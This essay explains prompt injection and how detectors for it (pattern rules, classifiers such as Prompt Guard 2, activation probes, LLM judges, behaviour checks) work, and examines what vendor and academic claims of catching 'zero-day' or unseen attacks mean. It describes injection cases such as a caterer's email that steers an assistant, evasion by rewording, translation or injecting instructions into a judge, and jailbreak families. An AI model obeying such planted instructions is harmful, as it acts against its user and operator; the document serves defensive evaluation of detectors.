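# Detecting zero-day prompt injection: what the claim means and what would validate it

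## Prompt injection and the tools that screen for it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them against the intent of its user or of the operator, the business that runs the software. The term dates from 2022. Since then, companies have connected LLMs to mailboxes, calendars, web browsers and payment systems, and a market has grown for detectors, which classify an input as an attack or benign before the model acts on it. Some makers claim that their detectors also catch "zero-day" injections, attacks of a kind new to the tool. How credible such a claim is depends partly on how the detector works and what its makers had to know when they built it.

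### Direct and indirect injection

An office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a caterer, includes a sentence below the lunch menu that tells any AI assistant processing the message to end its summary with a remark about the weather. If the assistant adds the remark, which the worker didn't ask for, the caterer has carried out a harmless prompt injection. An attacker might instead ask the assistant to forward a file or send a payment. Both examples appear in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026).

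The caterer's injection is indirect because it arrives in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the model's input, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's instructions. Indirect injections can be placed in many kinds of content. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, lists calendar descriptions, product reviews, table cells and answers on question-and-answer sites, and sorts the attacks by goal. Some make an agent (an LLM that can call tools) take a consequential action, some make it perform an unrelated task, and others only change how it answers the user's question.

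Prompt injection is possible because developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into one text, and the model predicts how that text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also smuggles commands into a field meant for data. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets a user's entry as a command. An LLM has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, a component that an outsider can induce to use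 privileges the outsider lacks.

A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection in that it is a prompt with which the user gets a model to break its safety rules. Willison (2024), the developer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using his term when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. The caterer's sentence meets this condition but breaks no safety rule, since remarks about the weather are allowed. A user who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock may have jailbroken it without injecting anything.

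Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that the 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both standard references, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. It also notes that product pages advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Datasets often pool the two as well. A high detection rate on a pooled set may therefore come mostly from catching jailbreaks, and a buyer could then infer little from it about whether the tool would catch an attack like the caterer's email.

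### How detectors work

In an agent, the detector usually sits between the tools and the model. It screens each email, web page or database record that a tool returns. If it flags one, the software either drops the text or halts the task and asks a person. Both responses cause problems when the flag is wrong. Dropping an email also removes any information the agent needed from it, as Help Net Security notes of one widely used detector.

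**Pattern rules** are the oldest design. Someone writes down phrases typical of attacks, usually as regular expressions (search patterns that allow some variation), and the detector flags any text that matches. Munirathinam (2026), whose open-source detector prompt-shield began as a set of such rules, says in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that they are fast and raise few false alarms on known attack vocabulary, but he concedes that they miss paraphrases and translations. Whoever writes the rules must know the attacker's wording in advance, and David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. A related design compares each input with a store of past attacks and flags close matches in meaning. It tolerates rewording better, but it misses attacks unlike any in the store in meaning.

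**Fine-tuned text classifiers** learn from labelled examples instead of relying on a list of phrases. The developer trains a small pre-trained language model on thousands of texts labelled as attack or benign, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. A prominent example is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two sizes, named for 86 million and 22 million parameters. It processes at most 512 tokens at once, so longer texts must be split into segments. In the documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit demand to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000.

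For such a classifier, an attack is whatever its developers labelled as one. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the training data combine public collections of benign and malicious prompts with synthetic injections and material from attacks on earlier versions. The "malicious" label covers text that explicitly attempts to override prior instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to succeed. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". The caterer's polite request contains no explicit attempt to override instructions, so it arguably falls outside what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect.

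Products with the same stated purpose can be built to flag different things. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (ProtectAI v2) describes a competing classifier that sorts English text into benign and injection, and states that the model does not detect jailbreaks. Despite this, the tags on the model's page list seven public datasets, including one made for classifying jailbreaks as well as a 2024 collection of mixed injection techniques.

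**Probes** take their evidence from inside the model that they protect. As an LLM processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier on top of one such list. In the simplest version the score is

s = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) first compresses and rescales the activations of a single layer. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces those activations anyway when it processes the prompt. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a variant for agents that works on a difference: it subtracts the activations for the user's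 prompt alone from those for the prompt together with the tool's response, so that what remains reflects the effect of the untrusted text.

A simple probe, like a text classifier, needs labelled attacks in advance. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks. A developer who switches models has to train a new probe.

**A language model used as a judge** needs no training on attacks. The developer writes a question for a general-purpose model to answer. Liu gives the model the user's request and one tool output, and asks if that output is an attempt to steer the assistant beyond the request. Liu then computes a score by dividing the probability that the model's first word is "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so the model need not write out a verdict. If the probability is 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No",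 the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The judge's results depend on how its question is worded rather than on training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared four wordings and found that the share of indirect injections caught varied widely, and the number of false alarms varied with it. Because a judge follows instructions, an attacker can also put instructions to it in the text it is checking. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) treats this as a weakness that ordinary text classifiers do not share. Even without detector training, a general-purpose model may have been trained on published attacks. To account for this, Liu included a judge whose training data end six months before the release of AgentDojo, one of the agent test suites in his study.

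**Checks on the model's behaviour** test how a text affects a model rather than how it is worded. In known-answer detection, the defender gives a model a trivial task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret code, and appends the suspect text. If the model doesn't return the code, something in the text has displaced the task. *PVDetector* (2026) describes several related methods. DataSentinel fine-tunes the checking model in a simulated contest with an attacker. JailGuard uses the fact that an adversarial input's effect on a model tends to change when the input is altered slightly. Attention Tracker monitors how the model distributes its attention, the internal weighting that determines which parts of the input shape the next token. MELON runs the protected model twice and compares the tool calls.

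Most of these checks rely on an assumption about what a successful attack does to a model, not on a catalogue of attacks, and they require extra runs or access to the model's internals. A detector can look for an injected instruction or for its influence on a model. The caterer's sentence is in the email whether or not the assistant obeys it. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect whether such an instruction is present, while a known-answer check detects influence on the model that runs the check, which may not be the model under attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore scores detectors separately on attacks that swayed the model and attacks that failed, counting an attack as failed if the model quoted, translated or refused the injected instruction. Without this separation, a test's detection rate mixes the ability to detect injected instructions with the ability to detect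 their influence.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly all of these designs can produce a score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores at or above it. Suppose an operator runs a detector on 100 attacks and 900 benign inputs, with the following invented results.

| Score | Attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 9 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 20 | 36 |
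| 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 15 | 135 |
| under 0.1 | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the top two rows, which contain 80 attacks and 45 benign inputs. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, 80 / 100 = 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, 45 / 900 = 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 / 125 = 64%. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and in this example they make up one input in ten, which is probably far more than an ordinary mailbox receives.

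Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false-positive rate to 9 / 900 = 1% and raises precision to 60 / 69, about 87%, but recall falls to 60%. Lowering it to 0.1 raises recall to 95% but also raises the false-positive rate to 20%. The detector is the same in all three cases, so a recall figure is of little use without its false-positive rate.

AUC, also written AUROC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Counting a full point when the attack scores higher and half a point when the two share a row gives

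60 × 895.5 + 20 × 873 + 15 × 787.5 + 5 × 360 = 84,802.5,

and 84,802.5 / 90,000 is about 0.94. (The 895.5, for instance, is the 891 benign inputs below the top row plus half of the 9 within it.)

This detector has an AUC of 0.94 but misses four attacks in ten at a false-positive rate of 1%. Real detectors can also combine a high AUC with low recall at that rate. On a private English-language jailbreak benchmark, Meta reports that AUC rose only from 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard to 0.998 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) distinguishes a ranking view of detection, which AUC captures, from a deployment view, in which the detector must allow or block each input and must raise few false alarms.

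### Where things stand in 2026

Detectors are now ordinary commercial components. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version, has 4,494,080 downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, though downloads don't measure working deployments. Microsoft's model catalogue also lists this version, as Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*. Groq offers the newer version, *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, as a hosted service for customers who would rather not run it themselves. Guardrail toolkits, which are packages of safeguards that developers put around a model, also include detectors. Liu attributes this to convenience, since a detector requires no change to the agent or the model.

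Even so, security specialists still treat the problem as open. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row in the new edition of OWASP's Top 10, published on August 4, 2026. It would not have made the list if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the danger were smaller than practitioners believe, so the ranking is better evidence of professional concern than of harm done.

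The technical case for concern does not depend on the count. At a London trade conference in June, Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. Fogel is an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Poireault's summary of his argument in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), models process everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably enforce different privileges for different parts of it. David C, who does not sell a detector, gives the same diagnosis. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. David C accepts that products can reduce the risk, but warns buyers to beware of any whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

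## What a tool asserts when it claims to find unseen attacks

The meaning of "zero-day" had already shifted once before anyone applied the term to prompt injection. Its origin is unclear. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) points to accounts of the Second World War, which use "zero day" for the date set for an attack, and to software pirates, who used it for a program they cracked and shared on the day of its official release.

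### From unknown flaws to unknown files

In software security the term describes a flaw. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines such an attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. The people who must fix the flaw have had zero days to do so. Bilge and Dumitras express the condition with two dates. If attackers first exploit the flaw on date tₑ and the public learns of it on date t₀, the attack is zero-day when

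t₀ > tₑ.

Neither date concerns the attacker's method, which may be old. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, give the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library that went undisclosed for more than eight years. The flaw was new, but attackers used it for a long-established aim, running their own code on other people's servers. Jibunoh and colleagues conclude that a new technique used against a known vulnerability is not a zero-day attack, and that researchers who count it as one inflate their detectors' results.

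They support this with 937 records of zero-day vulnerabilities and report that all the documented incidents involved undisclosed flaws. The count is weaker evidence than it seems because the two largest collections they used include only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure, so no other kind of attack could have appeared in them. The distinction between a new flaw and a new technique is valid even without the count.

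Antivirus companies applied the term to the malicious file instead of the flaw. IBM's *What is a zero-day exploit?* describes zero-day malware as a "similar but separate" concept, meaning malware that does not yet have a signature, the pattern that identifies a known file. Muttik, who worked for the antivirus company McAfee, objected in *Zero-day malware* that this covers nearly all contemporary malware, because its writers can check it against security products before they release it.

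The usage continued despite the objection. WatchGuard's *Over 1500% Increase in New, Unique Malware Highlights Growing Security Complexity* (2026) counts 23% of detected malware as zero-day threats because it got past signatures. This figure is a share of detections, so it excludes any malware that WatchGuard's other tools also missed.

The antivirus sense of "zero-day" can be tested. *Test Modules under Windows*, from the testing laboratory AV-TEST, describes a "0-day malware" test that uses only malware the laboratory discovered within the past 24 hours. The products stay online and keep receiving updates, so a vendor may have learned of a sample before the test. A pass could therefore mean either that the product recognised something new or that its maker reacted quickly.

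### How well the term fits prompt injection

The term "zero-day", in its strict sense, fits prompt injection poorly because the underlying weakness is public. It has had a name since 2022, and MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses has listed it as CWE-1427 since November 2024. New attacks still exploit this weakness, but usually with a new technique, new wording or a new channel for delivering the text.

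A flaw in one product can still be a zero-day in the strict sense. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 product vulnerabilities under the same weakness. One of them let logged-in users extract the hidden instructions of a product's chat assistant. If attackers exploit such a flaw before the maker knows of it, the attack is a zero-day, even if their text is a stock phrase that any pattern rule would catch. A detector may therefore block a zero-day attack without recognising anything new. It may also recognise a new technique when the flaw being exploited is already known.

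Vendors could fairly reply that they and their customers understand "zero-day" in the antivirus sense, which is old and widespread, but Muttik's objection applies to that sense too. A signature typically identifies a known file, and a malware writer can produce a new file by changing the old one slightly. The nearest equivalent for prompt injection is the exact wording, which an attacker can vary endlessly, as David C warned. Nearly every injection then counts as zero-day, so the claim is often true but gives a buyer very little information. Even a rule that searches for one notorious phrase detects "zero-day attacks" whenever somebody puts the phrase into a new sentence.

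### Four claims of rising strength

A more useful claim specifies what is new about the attack and how the tool responds to it. The main unit of novelty is the attack family, a group of attacks that share one technique, regardless of wording. The claim that a tool "detects unseen attacks" can mean four different things.

| Claim | Output the tool must produce | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
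| Rewording: it flags new wordings of a known family | An attack flag | Recall on fresh rewordings falls short of the stated rate |
| Unseen family: it flags a family absent from its training data | An attack flag | Recall falls short of the stated rate on a family that the training data demonstrably lack |
| Novelty: it marks an attack as new in kind | An attack flag and a separate mark for "unlike any known family" | It marks new families as known, or marks known attacks and harmless oddities as new attacks |
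| Discovery: it isolates and describes a new family | A group of inputs and a description of the technique they share | Analysts cannot use the description to sort further examples, or find that the group shares only a topic or a language |

The table includes a stated rate because a claim without one is almost impossible to refute, since a single missed attack refutes only a claim to catch everything. At the very least, recall must exceed the false-positive rate, because a tool that flags 5% of all inputs at random will also flag about 5% of any new attack family. A buyer would normally ask for recall far above the false-positive rate, at a threshold the maker has fixed in advance.

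Refuting the claim also requires agreement on what counts as an attack. Arcjet's *AI agent security*, a vendor's page, argues that a malicious request phrased as a plausible business instruction contains no attack pattern, so a classifier that passes it is working correctly. This is a frank account of classifiers' limits, but it also lets a maker declare a missed attack out of scope afterward, unless the maker defined the tool's scope beforehand.

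A tool raises the same alarm for a reworded version of a known attack as for an attack from an unseen family. An operator cannot tell from the alarm whether the attack was new to the tool, because that depends on what the tool was trained on. Suppose a tool catches 90% of the attacks in a supposedly unseen family, and an auditor then finds examples of that family in the training set. The tool may still be able to catch unseen families, but the 90% is no longer evidence that it can.

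To identify an attack as a new kind, a tool needs an output that an ordinary two-way classifier lacks, because the labels "attack" and "benign" do not distinguish new kinds of attack from known ones. Flagging unusual text is not enough, since a recipe in an unfamiliar dialect is unusual too. To support a claim of discovery, the tool must do part of a security analyst's work: pick out several related inputs from a stream of traffic, group them, and describe what the attackers are doing in terms that another person can apply to the next example.

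Each of the four claims is more ambitious than the last, but proving one does not always prove the earlier ones. A detector might catch a new family of attacks that happens to resemble its training examples, yet miss a clumsy translation of an attack it was trained on.

### What makers and researchers have claimed

ActiveFence, a company that sells safeguards for AI products, published *SPIRE* on October 30, 2025. It describes a detector that matches inputs by meaning against a store of short passages from past attacks. The company defines its "zero-day defense" as detecting newly observed attack patterns "within minutes of discovery", so somebody has to discover the attack first. ActiveFence is therefore claiming to catch reworded versions of known attacks and promising fast updates, which is close to the antivirus sense of "zero-day".

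In ActiveFence's own tests, SPIRE caught all the stored passages that staff inserted unchanged into benign prompts, and 81.7% of variations with a similar meaning. It flagged 0.5% of benign prompts. In a separate simulation, recall rose from 17% to 60% after the company added material from the training portion of the same dataset to the store. ActiveFence's wording leaves unclear whether the 17% is SPIRE's own recall before the update. If it is, it is the better guide to how well SPIRE detects attacks that nobody has yet added to the store.

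Alice describes the same tool more boldly on an undated page, claiming that SPIRE can detect "even previously unseen injection attempts" by analyzing intent and meaning. A reader could easily take this to mean that SPIRE detects unseen families of attacks, but a design that matches inputs against past attacks supports only the claim that it detects reworded versions of known ones.

Academic papers can overreach in the same way. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (January 2026), Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues present a method that measures how far a text's meaning has shifted from a clean version. They say it needs no "prior knowledge of attack types", which is at least an unseen-family claim. Yet before testing, they fine-tuned the model that represents the texts on examples from the same collection and the same five attack categories as the test. They explain that "zero-shot", meaning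 that no task-specific examples are needed, describes the method only after this fine-tuning. Their results therefore apply to the rewording claim, since the test used new examples of known categories.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, October 2025) makes the clearest unseen-family claim. It defines a novel jailbreak as one of a type the detector has not seen, so the detector is trained on every other type and tested on the one left out. An outsider can check a claim in this form. However, one sentence in the paper also says the test reflects whether the model can "recognize them as novel classes of jailbreak". That is a novelty claim, but the classifier only sorts prompts into jailbreak and non-jailbreak, so it has no output that could mark one as novel. None of these four sources claims discovery.

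ActiveFence automates some of the descriptive work involved in discovering attacks. One language model extracts suspicious passages from a prompt, and another gives each passage a risk label and a short explanation. But the prompts come from public collections of attacks and from the company's red teams, the staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, so the models are describing attacks that people have already found.

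### Unseen by whom

"Unseen" also needs a point of reference. In an invented example, a hobbyist posts a new injection technique on a forum in January. A laboratory trains a general-purpose language model on web text collected up to March. In May a vendor fine-tunes that model into a detector, using labelled attacks that don't include the technique. The vendor's staff notice the forum post in June, and a conference talk makes the technique widely known in August.

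In July the vendor can truthfully say that the technique is absent from the detector's training data and unknown to most of the public. But the vendor's own staff know about it, and the forum post may be in the base model's pretraining data, the general text from which that model first learned language. Whether the technique is "unseen" depends on which of these four the speaker means.

Outsiders often cannot check the training data. Meta describes the sources for Prompt Guard 2 only in general terms, so outsiders cannot search them for a particular attack. Protect AI's page lists public datasets that outsiders can search, but the list may be incomplete.

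Pretraining data are usually even harder to check, because they are vast and their owners seldom publish them. If a model has a stated cut-off date, as the judge Liu chose does, its pretraining data can't include copies of a later test, but they may still include earlier descriptions of the same technique.

What a vendor has seen changes quickly. Lakera says on its product page *prompt injection attacks* that its detector learns from more than 100,000 new adversarial samples each day. An attack that is new to Lakera one day could be in its data the next, so a claim about unseen attacks means little without the date and the version of the tool. The public record is the easiest of the four to search, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the attack was never published.

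### Hard cases

**A known technique in a rare language.** Every word of the attack is new to the detector, but translation is most naturally read as an extreme form of rewording, so a miss counts against the rewording claim. ActiveFence measured average recall of 72.3% on translated passages, with better results in mostly Latin-based languages than in some Asian ones. The company attributes the misses to its language representations and the way the software splits text into tokens. It suggests adding translated passages to the store, which would probably help but would also make those translations known attacks.

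Some classification schemes might treat the case differently. One of Sekar and colleagues' five categories, "encoding manipulation", includes obfuscated language. An analyst could file a translated attack there if the attacker chose the language to hide the instruction. The same text's family would then depend on the attacker's presumed motive.

An attacker can use an old technique in a new channel, for example by copying an instruction from a malicious email into a calendar invitation. The text hasn't changed, so a detector that flags the invitation hasn't shown that it can handle new techniques. If the operator never connected the detector to the calendar, the attack will get through, but this isn't evidence about the detector's accuracy. The attack could still reasonably be called new. Muttik considered reserving "zero-day malware" for malware that uses new attack vectors, targets or platforms,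 and the first calendar injection would qualify under that rule. It might also expose an undisclosed flaw in the calendar assistant, which would make it a zero-day in the strict sense.

An attack may combine two known techniques, such as role-play and disguising the instruction with unusual characters. Hawkins and colleagues allow a prompt to carry several labels, so under their scheme this attack would belong to two existing families, not a new one. This is a sensible default because their 15 patterns make 105 possible pairs, and if every pair counted as a family, a tool's maker could keep announcing new ones. The default fails when a combination works in a way that neither part does alone, for example if one half of the message seems harmless until the model has processed the other. An analyst then has grounds for naming a new family, but has to explain the mechanism.

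An attack may be known privately but never published, so a lack of published reports is poor evidence that it is new. A criminal group may have used a technique for a year before a researcher describes it. Bilge and Dumitras similarly found that, for most software flaws, nobody can establish whether the vendor or attackers discovered them first. They searched the download records of 11 million computers for files that antivirus software later recognised, and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously connected 11 of the 18 with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average.

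Vendors also know about attacks that haven't been published. ActiveFence runs attack campaigns with model developers and adds the results to its store of passages. If a company in that position tests its detector on attacks from its own campaigns, it can correctly call them unpublished, but they may not be new to the detector.

### Who decides that a family is new

Public catalogues don't define the boundaries between families of attacks, so in practice whoever compiles a dataset or runs a test draws them. For example, MITRE puts all prompt injection caused by badly built prompts under one entry, CWE-1427, because it classifies the weakness in the software and not the attacker's technique.

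Hawkins and colleagues based their jailbreak categories on an earlier scheme of ten patterns in three broad types. After reading newer jailbreaks, they extended the scheme and added a fourth type, "ethical appeal", in which the user gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. Another study they cite counts 21 categories. A coarse scheme and a fine one can both describe the same prompts accurately, but the choice of scheme affects how hard it is to detect a "new" family.

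Three of the five families that Hawkins and colleagues held out belong to one type, privilege escalation, in which the prompt tells the model it has special powers or permissions. Two of the three have the same one-line definition, perhaps through an editing slip. When the researchers left one of these families out of training, its close relatives stayed in, and they acknowledge that this helped the detector. Treating the whole type as one family would have made the test harder, even with the same prompts. Ethical appeal, which had no such relatives, is a better example of a new technique.

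The labels are another source of doubt. Hawkins and colleagues labelled some of the jailbreaks by hand and the rest with a classifier that was more than 80% accurate. Some members of a held-out family probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label, and if so, the family was not wholly unseen.

A maker who chooses the attack families after seeing the results can present a caught attack as a new family and dismiss a missed one as out of scope. To prevent this, someone other than the maker should write down the families and the rule for assigning attacks to them before the test begins.

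## Unfamiliar inputs, shifted inputs and hostile inputs

A tester can use a written list of attack families to determine which attacks are new, but plenty of harmless input is new too. For example, when a company opens an office in Lisbon, its mail assistant may start receiving harmless emails in Portuguese. Some detection methods learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it. These methods appeal to people worried about zero-day attacks because they seem to need no examples of attacks. However, they work only to the extent that attacks look unusual and harmless inputs don't.

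### Three ways in which the data can change

Let x be an input and y its correct label, 1 for an attack and 0 for benign. The inputs that reach a detector, together with their labels, follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(x) is how common each text is, P(y) is how common attacks are, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given text is an attack. Any of the three can differ between the data used to develop a detector ("old") and the traffic it now receives ("new").

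In a shift of inputs, usually called covariate shift, the texts change and the labelling rule does not:

P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x).

The Portuguese emails are an example. In a shift of attack frequency, attacks become more or less common but look the same as before:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), while P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y).

This happens if a criminal group starts sending the same injections ten times as often. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay where they were, since each is a share within one class, although precision changes. (Strictly, P(y | x) moves too, because any suspicious text is now more likely to be an attack.) In a shift of the labelling rule, the same text acquires a different label:

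P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x).

If an operator used to let calendar entries set reminders but now forbids them from giving the assistant any instructions, some entries become attacks even though they read the same as before. An operator can track changes in the input distribution, P(x), without labels by comparing this month's emails with last month's. But detecting a change in which inputs count as attacks requires people to label new inputs, which is the purpose of active monitoring.

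A new attack family changes P(x | y = 1), the distribution of texts among attacks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) separates covariate shifts, which preserve the label, from semantic shifts, which introduce a class the model has no label for, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. A new injection family can be either, depending on the labels. If the labels are "attack" and "benign", the new family is a covariate shift, and the detector can still classify it correctly. If the labels are family names, it is a semantic shift, and no available label is correct. The unseen-family claim concerns the "attack" and "benign" labels, and the novelty claim concerns the family names.

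Researchers use several terms for detecting unusual inputs, none of which is defined by whether the input is harmful. Anomaly detection flags inputs that differ greatly from most others, even if they come from the usual source. For example, a genuine forty-page contract is an anomaly in a mailbox of short notes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to determine whether an input came from a different distribution. Novelty detection, in the one-class form that matters most here, is OOD detection with a single known class, such as benign email.

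### The same words with two labels

P(y | x) is unusually unstable in prompt injection because the label often depends on something outside the text. "Forward the latest invoice" is a legitimate request when the user types it. On a web page that an agent happens to read, the same words are an injection. If c stands for the context, meaning where the text came from and what the user wanted, then

P(y = 1 | x) = Σ P(y = 1 | x, c) · P(c | x), summed over the contexts c.

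In an invented example, the sentence appears 100 times in a month, 90 times typed by users and 10 times on web pages. If it is never an attack when a user types it and always an attack on a web page, the chance that any one copy is an attack is 10%. The operator then connects the agent to a browser, and the next month 80 of the 100 copies come from web pages, which raises the chance to 80% even though the wording is the same. A detector that receives only the text must give all 100 copies the same score. In the first month it therefore either raises 90 false alarms or misses 10 attacks, and more training data of the same kind would not help.

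*AlignSentinel* labels an input relative to a higher-priority instruction. That instruction is the user's prompt when the input is a tool's response, and the operator's system prompt when the input comes from the user. An input is misaligned if it contains an instruction that attempts to override the higher-priority task, aligned if its instruction is consistent with that task, and otherwise a non-instruction input. In the paper's example of an aligned instruction, a grammar-checking tool returns "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant. A detector that treats every instruction in a tool's response as hostile would flag this advice.

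The method distinguishes the classes by recording how strongly each token of the input attends to each token of s. For every pair of tokens, it collects one number per attention head per layer. One variant averages these lists over all pairs and then classifies the average. Another first passes each list through a small encoder, and this variant did better. The researchers measured weaker attention to s from misaligned inputs than from the others. They also report that using three classes worked better than using two, even for finding misaligned inputs alone. They suggest that aligned and misaligned instructions are easy to confuse because they can share most of their wording.

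The benchmark behind these results is synthetic, with instances written by GPT-4o for ten agents in each of eight domains. For direct injections, the researchers put constraints into the system prompt and then had the user's prompt agree with or oppose them. Real cases can be less clear. The caterer's request for a remark about the weather at the end of a summary neither opposes the summary nor helps with it, and the three definitions don't settle how to classify it. *AlignSentinel* learns from labelled misaligned instructions, so having the context removes one source of error but doesn't prepare the detector for techniques missing from its training data. The method also needs the user's request and the model's attention maps, which a text classifier that screens documents on their own doesn't have.

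### Crossing familiar with hostile

Unfamiliarity and hostility are separate properties, so an input can have either, both or neither. The following hypothetical example has 10,000 inputs. An input is "familiar" if it resembles what the operator has received before.

| | Benign | Hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,775 | 20 | 9,795 |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 5 | 205 |
| Total | 9,975 | 25 | 10,000 |

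The 200 unfamiliar benign inputs might include the Portuguese emails, reports in a new format or pasted error logs. The 20 familiar attacks include stock phrases that have circulated for years and injections worded like everyday business requests. Five attacks use a technique and a style that the operator has never seen.

A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would flag all 205 unfamiliar inputs and nothing else. Only five of those (2.4%) would be attacks, and the detector would miss the other 20 attacks. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that it catches 100% of unfamiliar attacks. Better engineering couldn't improve this result, because the detector already identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly. If the operator added a second tool that caught every familiar attack with no false alarms, the two together would catch all 25 attacks, but 200 of their 225 flags would still be false alarms.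 Separating those 200 from the five unfamiliar attacks would require judging whether each input is hostile, which is what the operator wanted the detector to do.

How useful unfamiliarity is as a warning sign depends heavily on how varied the benign traffic is. A tool that returns only exchange rates should never return a paragraph of prose, so almost any unfamiliar output from it is worth checking. In a general mailbox or on the open web, benign content varies so much that unfamiliar input is often harmless.

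Security researchers met the same difficulty long before LLMs. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) examined why anomaly detectors based on machine learning were popular in network intrusion research but little used in real networks. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that are new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity and has to treat everything else as anomalous. This is safe only if the examples cover nearly all normal activity, and network traffic is too diverse for that. Even when a detector correctly flags something unusual, an analyst still has to work out whether it matters. Natural language is at least as diverse as network traffic, so their argument probably applies just as strongly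 to prompt injection.

### What no test can guarantee

The table assumed a detector that recognises unfamiliarity perfectly. There are also limits on how well any detector can do so, and the simplest needs only a few steps. A test divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it passes. Call the set it passes the acceptance region, A. To be usable, the test must pass nearly all benign inputs, so if its false-positive rate is α, then

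P_benign(x in A) = 1 − α.

If attacks follow some distribution Q, recall is the share of them that falls outside the region:

recall = 1 − Q(x in A).

The benign data doesn't constrain Q, the distribution of attacks. If all of an attacker's texts lie inside A, the region the detector accepts, then Q(x in A) = 1 and recall is zero. Shrinking A catches more attacks, but every reduction also flags benign inputs. The danger is real only if A contains text that works as an attack. The invoice sentence is hostile or legitimate depending on its source, so a detector that reads only text must often accept such sentences.

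Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a stronger result, which holds even if the defender knows the benign distribution P exactly and the test can compute any score from a single input. Unless the input can almost always be recovered from its score, there are distributions other than P against which the test does no better than chance at any threshold.

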